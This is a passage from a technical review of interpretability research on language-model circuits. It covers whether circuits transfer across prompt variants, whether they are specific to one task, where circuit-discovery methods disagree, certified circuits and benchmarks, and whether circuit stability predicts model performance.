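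To see whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared under all five conditions and added the ones particular to a single band's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the two, 97%, is what they call transfer efficiency. The lowest figure was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 0.03 at most. (They describe the added connections as ones found in a single band only. The gains equal the whole gap between the common connections and the full circuit, however, and elsewhere they credit that gap to connections that several bands share. The added set was therefore probably everything in the band's circuit outside the common part. On that reading the test still shows that one band's circuit works on the others.)

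The connections that appear under all five conditions recover 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Those that appear under at least three of the five recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict intersection seems to fail because the network has several workable routes and the search keeps a somewhat different selection each time.

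To check that their method doesn't always report transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on a case where transfer should fail. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The method then gave a transfer efficiency of about −6% between the two rules. It can evidently distinguish mechanisms this different, but subtler differences in an ordinary language model would be harder to detect.

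The pattern also held for subject-verb agreement. Across 75 more circuits, with subjects of varying frequency, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and the connections present under at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

Two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations at the final position between prompts from different bands, and in models above 70 million parameters the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. That figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was in the last fifth of the network in all of these models. Activations that late may hold little besides the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had reached the answer in different ways. Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common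 words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the bigger rare-word circuits contain most of what the others need.

### Trying a circuit on another version of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied a transfer test to prompt changes larger than a change in word frequency. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, entity binding (the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name what a given box contains), addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (active or passive) or domain (names or single letters). They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

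Each variant's circuit consists of the top 5% of connections as ranked by EAP-IG on 600 prompts. A circuit from variant $i$ fails to transfer to variant $j$ if it is less faithful there than $j$'s own circuit by more than the measurement noise. The table shows how many pairs of variants had transfer in both directions, one direction or neither.

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
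| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits were interchangeable in 43 of 136 pairs (32%). If we count each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded (63%). Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than having no circuit.

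Most failures to transfer were in one direction only, often for understandable reasons. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. The rare-word circuits behaved similarly. This pattern suggests that a researcher who can run only one search should run it on the harder version of the task.

Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction.

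Finding one circuit for a varied set of prompts does not solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits. High faithfulness on a varied dataset can therefore mean that the circuit combines two different mechanisms.

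Their remedy is to group the prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. They also gave the algorithm the number of groups, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know.

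### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is what the researchers changed. Swapping rare words for common ones leaves the prompt's cues intact, since the same copying rule works at the same positions. Putting the recipient second creates a new cue, and asking about the eighth object may call for a different way of finding it. Subject-verb agreement gives the best comparison because two of the studies used it. When Wu and colleagues changed the template, some pairs of circuits shared almost nothing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern and changed the nouns, the average overlap between bands was 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the model, about the same as between reruns on one band. The two studies also used different models and discovery methods, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that a prompt's form matters more than its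 vocabulary.

The studies also differ in what they measured. Franco et al. and Wu et al. mainly measured how much the circuits overlap, but circuits with little overlap can still transfer nearly perfectly. Their results would be stronger if they had run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts throughout. This objection does not apply to Rai et al., who ran transfer tests and still found failures.

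The two transfer tests also use different standards. Rai and colleagues count a failure whenever the shortfall exceeds the noise, while Bayat Makou and colleagues report what fraction of the benefit carries over. That fraction was high, but the small advantage of a band's own circuit was statistically significant in all five models. The drop on rare words in their largest model might well have counted as a failure under Rai and colleagues' rule. Rai and colleagues score the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues score accuracy, which measures only whether the model gets the answer right.

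Whether a circuit appears to transfer also depends on how finely it is tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, which restores much of the network that the search rejected. Scoring at source level instead of edge level raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, with the largest gain in the largest model. Source-level tests are therefore likely to show transfer whether or not the circuits are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues' 87% is closer to a source-level score, because they kept or ablated whole heads.

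This explains why some older circuits looked more robust than they were, but not why the two transfer studies disagree, since both define circuits by individual connections. It does help with the findings of Franco and colleagues, who go a level deeper and examine which signal travels along a connection. Two prompts can produce different signals on the same connection, and an edge-level test would count the circuits as the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they did not test for specialisation inside a component or at particular positions in the prompt. Both groups could therefore be right about GPT-2 small's Name Mover Head, which keeps the same function while its inputs change.

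A circuit may also fail to transfer because of the search that found it. If a network has two adequate routes and the search keeps only the one that does slightly better on the prompts it was given, the resulting circuit may do badly on a variant that relies more on the other route, even if the model always uses both. To separate this from a real change of mechanism, one could find circuits for, say, ten wordings, keep the connections that most of them share, and test those connections on an eleventh. Success would be evidence for a mechanism that survives rewording. Merging all ten circuits would not provide this evidence, because a merged circuit can be faithful to prompts that have no mechanism in common.

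Faithfulness scores on individual prompts are a poor way to find a circuit's failures. Faithfulness divides the circuit's behaviour by the full model's, so the score can become extreme when the model barely prefers the right answer and the divisor is close to zero. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a circuit's error on a single prompt was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as they added more. They show that most such extreme values come from the division, not from a missing part of the circuit.

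### A guarantee about the examples

The method in *Certified Circuits* limits how much a circuit can depend on the researcher's choice of prompts. It works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example at random with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on the rest, and does this 1,000 times. A connection enters the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than $\tau$ of the runs reject it. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the connection out.

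The guarantee is that the decision on a certified connection survives any $r$ changes to the examples, whether someone adds, deletes or replaces them. The reasoning is simple. A changed example can affect a run only if that run keeps it. With $p = 0.95$ and nine changed examples, a run deletes all nine with probability $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$, so the changes can affect at most 37% of runs. If more than 90% of runs selected a connection before, more than 53% still select it, which is a majority. In general, the majority holds as long as

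$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

These settings give $r = 9$ for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which had a dataset of 100 prompts. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9% because the method estimates the fractions from a finite number of runs. The theorem states that the connection keeps its certified status, but the proof shows only that the majority does not flip. A connection at 53% would keep its majority but no longer clear the 90% bar. Two other tasks reached $r = 42$ and $r = 50$, but with $p = 0.99$, so each run kept on average one prompt out of 100.

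The nine replacements can be anything, including rewordings or prompts in Morse code. But the guarantee covers only what the search returns. It doesn't ensure that the model uses the circuit on the new prompts or that the circuit gives the right answers there. It also doesn't apply if a researcher rewrites all 100 prompts in a new template.

The researchers tested the circuit on new kinds of prompt in a separate, empirical experiment. When they added distracting clauses to the Mary-and-John sentences, the certified circuit still reached 100% accuracy, but it needed 49% of the network's connections, compared with 13% on the original kind of sentence. They chose the best settings separately for each kind of prompt, which makes the result look better. On a harder version with distractions, the circuit got 91% right and the full model 79%, so a circuit's accuracy on new prompts can overstate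 the model's.

### Prompts that nobody tried

How well a circuit applies to an untried prompt depends on how that prompt differs from the ones used to find the circuit. If only the vocabulary changes, the evidence that the circuit still applies is fairly good, at least for two simple tasks in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If the sentence structure or the difficulty changes, the circuit is only a hypothesis about how the model handles the new prompt, and by Rai and colleagues' count it would be wrong more than a third of the time. None of these studies tested a model larger than about eight billion parameters.

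Wu and colleagues may be too pessimistic, because a task can have endless templates without using endless circuits. In GPT-2 small, 15 wordings in two name orders produced two groups. If a researcher draws 30 wordings at random and every one uses a known circuit, then with 95% confidence fewer than 10% of wordings drawn in the same way use anything else ($0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$). This result would be useful for ordinary use of the model, but not for wordings that the sampling would never produce, such as one that a determined attacker invents.

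These experiments also used prompts on which the model mostly succeeds. Franco and colleagues traced only correct answers, and Rai and colleagues excluded models that did badly on a task. The experiments show which of several working mechanisms a prompt activates. Comparing circuits from successful prompts cannot show whether a mechanism is present but unused when the model fails, which one would need to know for a capability that most wordings miss, such as the adder that only 5% of wordings reach.

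Dependence on wording is also a serious problem for anyone who wants to control a behaviour by intervening on its circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that pushed the model towards plural verbs on one prompt and used it in the same way on another, where it pushed the model towards singular verbs.

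## Whether a circuit belongs to one capability

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for addition that still appears under every rewording of the prompt anyone tries. To treat the circuit's strength as a measure of how well the model can add, the researcher has to assume that the circuit does something for addition that it doesn't do for everything else. Some parts of a network may matter for addition only because they matter for every task, and ablating them would ruin the model's grammar as well as its sums.

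### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a school science exam unrelated to ARC-AGI.

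For each task they took 1,000 prompts and defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these circuits. They did this with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP calculates the score's sensitivity to each activation using modified rules that keep the total credit constant as it passes back from layer to layer.

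They then repeated everything with individual neurons instead of components. A neuron is one number inside an MLP block. These models have 234 to 1,188 components but 230,000 to 350,000 neurons.

Li and Subramani report three quantities. **Reuse** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

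**Necessity** compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of other components of the same size:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed})-\text{acc}(S\text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}.$$

This is stricter than the necessity score of Barez and colleagues, which doesn't compare against a random set. The **specificity gap** for a task $A$ is the drop in accuracy on $A$ from removing $A$'s own circuit, minus the average drop on $A$ from removing each other task's circuit. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 70 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 69 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

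| Circuit made of | Method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are stable from prompt to prompt but are not specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing the circuit for science questions hurts addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three were within about a point of zero. Neuron circuits are fairly specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit recur often enough to count as part of the task's circuit. These results hardly changed when Li and Subramani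 replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

The EAP-IG circuits may overlap so much because they contain nearly every MLP block. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components, of which 28 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% for an average addition prompt consists of all 28 MLP blocks and 42 attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them are MLP blocks, out of 26 in the whole model. Switching off nearly every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on any task.

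The same counts cast some doubt on the necessity figures. The random set should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B leaves no MLP blocks to choose from. As a result, the circuit probably looks more necessary than it is.

Li and Subramani also looked for components specific to one task. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, then removed each set separately. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as the task they came from. Addition was the exception. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so these models seem to have some parts that are mainly for adding.

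A finer description of circuits may not solve the problem. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of these features were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific, but their reuse was only 17%, compared with 9% for neurons and over 90% for components.

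The Mary-and-John task may help explain why reuse is so low. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. Similarly, GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads stay the same while the names they copy change. A feature circuit probably includes both the mechanism and the data it processes.

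Reuse would be a poor measure of capability in any case. Li and Subramani found that in another model, OLMo-2-1B, reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although accuracy was around chance for most of training.

Circuits for different tasks may overlap because models learn general operations, such as looking something up in the prompt, and reuse them. Li and Subramani take this possibility seriously, and such reuse could be part of why models cope with new tasks. Overlap would then not be a defect, but the strength of the shared circuitry would measure something like general ability. An evaluator who wants to know about one dangerous skill would still have to find what else that skill requires. The largest model Li and Subramani studied had 4 billion parameters, and they note that a bigger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

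### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often disagree about which components matter. For the same task in the same model, their component circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks have an average index of 0.56. If every circuit had 50 components, the two methods would share about 19 of them when looking at one task, while EAP-IG alone would share 36 between addition and, say, science questions. (Two random selections of a tenth of the components would have an index of about 0.05, so both numbers are well above chance.)

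This matters for any measurement that relies on recognising a circuit. People who design psychological tests want two different tests of the same trait to agree more closely than two similar tests of different traits. When the reverse happens, the scores reflect the kind of test more than the trait. An evaluator might keep a library of known circuits and check whether a new version of a model still contains the one for some dangerous skill. A harmless task might produce an overlap of 0.56 with that circuit, while the dangerous skill itself, traced with a different method, might produce only 0.23. If everyone had to use EAP-IG, the numbers would be comparable, but the evaluator still would not know which skill the overlap reflects.

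The results are better for some other combinations. RelP's circuits for different tasks share between 11% and 31% of their combined components, depending on the model and circuit size, which is about as much as the two methods' circuits for the same task share. Among neurons, same-task circuits overlap more, as they should. The two methods' circuits for the same task have an index of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except for the two halves of the science exam.

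To decide which method to believe, one needs a way to score them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for this, with four tasks and fixed pairs of original and corrupted prompts. They start from faithfulness, which for a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A researcher can usually make a circuit more faithful by adding connections, so a single value says little about the method. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and compute two areas from the resulting curve:

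$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. A high CPR means that the method finds parts that help the model get the answer right. A low CMD means that its circuits behave like the model at every size, including where the model does badly.

EAP-IG did best on average. Its CMD was 0.03 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

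Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to do the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they could check each method's ranking of connections against the true circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG scored 0.71. A simpler method that replaces activations with averages scored 0.78, although its circuits in GPT-2 small were much less faithful (a CMD of 0.28). Patching every connection exactly, the most faithful method in GPT-2 small, scored 0.28, worse than guessing. This is one small model, and exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Still, the method with the most faithful circuits may not be the best at identifying which connections belong to the true circuit.

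The leaderboard has changed since then. Three teams entered eight methods in a 2025 competition, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the best scores came from combining several existing methods. By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) was in first place with an average score of 5.6. This is presumably its CPR, which would be 1 for circuits that matched the model exactly at every size. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that push against the right answer, so CPR doesn't measure the model's own performance.

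*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP also does well on this benchmark, at least for connections between larger parts of Llama 3.1. Both methods can score well and still disagree, because one task can have several faithful circuits with little in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found such circuits with three other discovery methods. Neither CPR nor CMD takes the circuits of other tasks into account, so a method can score well with circuits that consist largely of parts every task uses.

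A different part of MIB tests whether researchers can locate a specific step in a computation instead of a set of parts. For two-digit addition, the step is carrying the one. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and overwrites the activations thought to hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If those activations do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Even at the best layer, the best technique produced the expected answer 66% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 46% in Gemma-2 2B. The techniques may have been too weak, or the models may not add the way schoolchildren do, a possibility that an inspector searching for an addition circuit has to allow for.

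### What counts as the same circuit

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how a careless comparison can make circuits appear to agree. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one of the simplest tasks, the model is given proofs of $p$ and $q$ and has to prove "$p$ and $q$". The names and irrelevant premises vary at random but the proof rules don't, so a difference between two circuits can't come from a hidden change in the task.

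Sheng and Fu compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a version in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The overlap was low for groups of connections, sometimes close to the random baseline, and much higher for the ten top-scoring attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the high overlap depended on breaking ties by a fixed rule. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

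For example, two models might each have only four high-scoring heads, with none in common, and hundreds of heads tied for fifth place. A rule that takes tied heads in the order they are listed would fill the other six places with the same heads in both models. The two sets would then share six of 14 distinct heads, for a Jaccard index of 0.43, even though the models have no high-scoring heads in common.

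Sheng and Fu also found a set of components specific to one ability, combining two rules. Some of their tasks require this, as in proving "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" when nothing is known about $r$. The circuits for these tasks include components that are absent from the single-rule circuits. Ablating those components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact. Finding the circuits for "and" and for "or" would therefore not have shown an evaluator that the model could combine the two. However, these models were trained only on proofs, and in a general language model many more tasks compete for the same components.

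Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested specificity by keeping circuits instead of removing them. For each of ten tasks in five models, they took the top 2.5% of connections ranked by EAP-IG as the circuit. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, setting every connection outside it to its value on the corrupted prompt. The table shows the faithfulness of some of these circuits in Qwen3-8B. "Spelling out" means writing 2 * 12 + 3 as "two times twelve plus three", without calculating the result.

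| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit found on sums written in digits does nearly as well on sums in words as the circuit found on sums in words, so it does more than read digits. Neither circuit works on grammar tasks. This is the best evidence so far that one can attribute a circuit to an ability across a change of notation, although the digit circuit reproduces only 60% of the model's preference for the right answer even on its own task.

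The other entries are harder to interpret. Spelling out a sum requires no arithmetic, yet the circuit for spelling gets 0.48 on sums in digits. Kisako and colleagues suspect that 2.5% of the connections is more than spelling needs and that the extra connections happen to help with sums. When they instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, the transfer from spelling to sums shrank. The apparent sharing between the two abilities therefore depended partly on how large the researchers let the circuits be.

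The circuits also generally overlapped little, even where they transferred well. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found the same mismatch with five tasks that test knowledge of language itself and five that use language for some other purpose. Overlap did not separate the two groups, but each group's circuits performed better on tasks within the group than on tasks outside it.

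Li and Subramani's results and those of Kisako and colleagues could both be true of one network, although they look opposed. Suppose sums and grammar both need a shared core, and each also needs some parts of its own. Removing either circuit removes the core and ruins both tasks, so neither circuit seems specific. Keeping only the grammar circuit leaves the core but not the arithmetic parts, so sums fail and the circuits seem separate. The two studies also used different units, which could matter because two circuits can share a component without sharing its connections. Someone who claims to have removed a dangerous capability by ablating its circuit should therefore show that the model still does other things well, because the drop in the dangerous skill may otherwise only reflect general damage to the model.

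### From one token to a long task

Most of these experiments score only the first token of the answer, which can hide a circuit's failure on the rest. One of Kisako and colleagues' tasks asks for the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5. The answer is "2 * 5", but the score checks only whether the model prefers "2" to "6". In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit found on a task about categories (roses are flowers) scored 0.26 on this task, slightly above the 0.24 of the task's own circuit. In Qwen3-8B, the grammar circuits scored more than half as high as the task's own circuit. When the researchers rescored the same Qwen3-8B circuits on the complete answer, the grammar and category circuits scored lower, so the first-token test had overstated how well they did the task.

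Multiple-choice questions also have one-token answers, but they require much more varied knowledge than templates do. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) distinguishes a capability circuit, which averages over many prompts that need the same skill, from a query circuit, which explains the answer to one question. Wu and Barez searched for query circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 connections, using questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects.

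A circuit's score depends on how far its preference for the right answer deviates from the whole model's, divided by how much corrupting the question changes the model's preference. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model exactly and 0 if its deviation is at least as large as the change caused by corruption. With EAP-IG alone, a circuit needed about half of all the connections to average 0.6.

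Wu and Barez then had another language model write nine rewordings of each question. They found a circuit from the original and from each rewording, and kept whichever of the ten best reproduced the model's answer to the original. These circuits had an average score of 0.6 with only 1.3% of the connections. That average is somewhat inflated, because Wu and Barez selected the circuits using the same score they report. To check whether the selected circuits were flukes, they compared circuits of 500 connections for one Mary-and-John prompt. All the circuits shared 66 connections, far more than chance would produce, but more than 85% of each circuit was not common to all of them.

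Averaging helped on the Mary-and-John task, where a capability circuit with 1,000 connections recovered about 65% of GPT-2 small's performance, while single-prompt circuits of the same size averaged less than 50%. On the exam questions, averaging over the rewordings of a question did no better than using the question by itself. A capability such as knowledge of virology is probably more like the exam, because it consists of thousands of separate facts and inferences. If each question needs its own circuit, an evaluator has to choose a set of questions, and the result depends on that choice just as a benchmark score does.

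The gap widens when the model writes a long answer. A model that writes a 2,000-token answer makes 2,000 predictions, and the prompt for each one includes everything it has written so far. Researchers don't write these prompts, and a different word early in the answer can change the ones that follow. Circuit tracing, which builds a graph of the features behind a prediction, explains one next token at a time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies it to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a different approach because circuit tracing "remains labor-intensive and limited to individual examples".

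*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads behind one kind of step at a time in a long chain of reasoning, such as choosing which premise to use next. It changes a fact or a rule in the prompt so that the model should choose differently at that step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tried to push a model towards step-by-step reasoning by patching in activations from a run in which the model reasoned that way. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so the researchers patched many heads together.

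Even a perfect account of every step would not show how well a model does on the whole task. If a task takes 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake is fatal, it succeeds 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$). A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do much better. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which are models that act through software over many turns. Their failures build up over long sequences of actions, and the computation behind a failure may be spread over many components and points in time. In contrast, most successful explanations in mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

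*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found one mechanism that carries over to long tasks. Agents work from prompts of several hundred tokens that list the available tools, and at each turn the model either calls a tool or answers directly. For each of seven models, the researchers derived a vector from pairs of prompts that differed in the verb of the request, with one asking for action and the other only for analysis. Adding the vector to the activations made the model call a tool when the request asked for analysis, and subtracting it stopped the model from calling one when the request asked for action. The same vectors, without adjustment, also controlled the decision in conversations with many turns and several tools.

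So a researcher can sometimes study a recurring decision on short prompts and then find it again in a long task. But the vector controls only whether the model calls a tool. Choosing the right tool and using its result well are separate abilities, and they make up much of what an evaluator would want to measure.

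## Whether circuit structure predicts how well a model performs

An evaluator would not need a full account of a model's circuits if some number computed from their structure reliably rose and fell with the model's performance. Researchers have proposed several such numbers since 2025. A useful one should require few test prompts with known answers, because otherwise it depends on the choice of prompts as much as an ordinary test does. It should also predict performance better than an easily obtained measure, such as accuracy on questions the evaluator already has.

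### Doing every version of a task the same way

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) starts from the idea that a model that has really learned a task should do every version of it in the same way. For example, a single procedure can decide whether a string of bits of any length contains an even number of ones. A model that has learned a separate procedure for each length must fail beyond some length, because it can store only a limited number of procedures.

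Sun gives every connection in the network a score, which avoids having to choose a cut-off for what belongs to the circuit. The score of a connection $e$ is

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with $e$ ablated, $L$ rates an output against the right answer $y$, and the average runs over the task's prompts $x$. Sun calls the whole set of scores a soft circuit. In practice Sun estimates the scores with EAP-IG.

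Sun then divides the task into subtasks and finds a soft circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$. The similarity $K$ of two soft circuits is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the connections in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A model's stability is

$$\inf_{S\in\mathscr{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big].$$

Here $S$ is one way of dividing up the task and $\mathscr{P}$ is a collection of such divisions. The average is over random pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks drawn more often, and the model's score is its average on the division where it does worst.

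This weighting is a problem for anyone looking for hidden capabilities. In the network where only 5% of wordings reach the adder, two randomly drawn prompts both reach it or both miss it with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and their similarity is then 1. Even if the circuits for prompts that reach the adder had nothing in common with the circuits for prompts that miss it, so that $K = 0$ between them, the stability would be 0.905. Sun intends rare subtasks to count for little, reasoning that the skills they require are unimportant, but those skills may be the important ones for an evaluator worried about misuse.

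The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 79,000 connections, and sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. Every combination of lengths was a subtask, which makes 64, and each prompt included three worked examples. Sun treated two subtasks as equivalent if their soft circuits had a similarity of at least 0.6. This sorted the 64 subtasks into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length;
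- the lengths differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has only one digit.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is a single family, and near 1 each subtask forms its own. But a plot of the soft circuits, made without the threshold, showed similar groups.

A model that had learned that order doesn't matter in addition could treat 12345 + 67 and 67 + 12345 alike. But Gemma's soft circuits for the two orders belong to different families, and its accuracy differs too. On 1,000 problems per subtask, it did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Adding a digit to one number can also move a sum into another family. For example, accuracy drops steeply when a sum of two six-digit numbers becomes a sum of a six-digit and a seven-digit number, which belongs to a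 different family.

This is suggestive, but Sun had to test the model on all 64 subtasks to see the accuracy gaps, which are visible in those results without the circuits. Sun doesn't quantify how well circuit similarity predicts the size of a gap, or whether it predicts better than the difference in the numbers' lengths. Computing the similarities also requires prompts with known answers for every subtask, a division of the task that Sun made by hand, and an attribution method. Different attribution methods rank the same model's components differently. Spearman's correlation gives every connection equal weight, so the order of the many connections that do almost nothing may count for more than the order of the few that matter.

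Sun also fitted curves to the accuracies within two families, using

$$y = b - c\,(0.95)^{ax},$$

where $x$ is the total number of digits. The idea is that a long sum consists of many one-digit sums, each about 95% reliable, so the errors compound. The fits are excellent ($R^2$ above 0.99), but each curve has three free parameters and only eight points to fit. Because $a$ is free, the curve can also fall at any rate, so a good fit does not confirm that the errors compound in the way Sun expects.

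Whether circuit stability is desirable depends on the task, as Sun found by testing phi-1.5 on true-or-false expressions. If an expression contains only "not", extra brackets don't change its value. Yet phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. Once "and" is allowed, brackets can matter. For example, "not True and False" is false, but "not (True and False)" is true. (Sun's own example, which compares "(not False) and True" with "not False and True", doesn't work, because both are true under the usual rules.) The circuits differed here too, but Sun considers this a good sign, because the model should treat the two kinds of expression differently and its accuracy held up. An evaluator therefore has to understand the task to know whether a change of circuit is good or bad, and one who is looking for an unfamiliar capability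 may not understand it.

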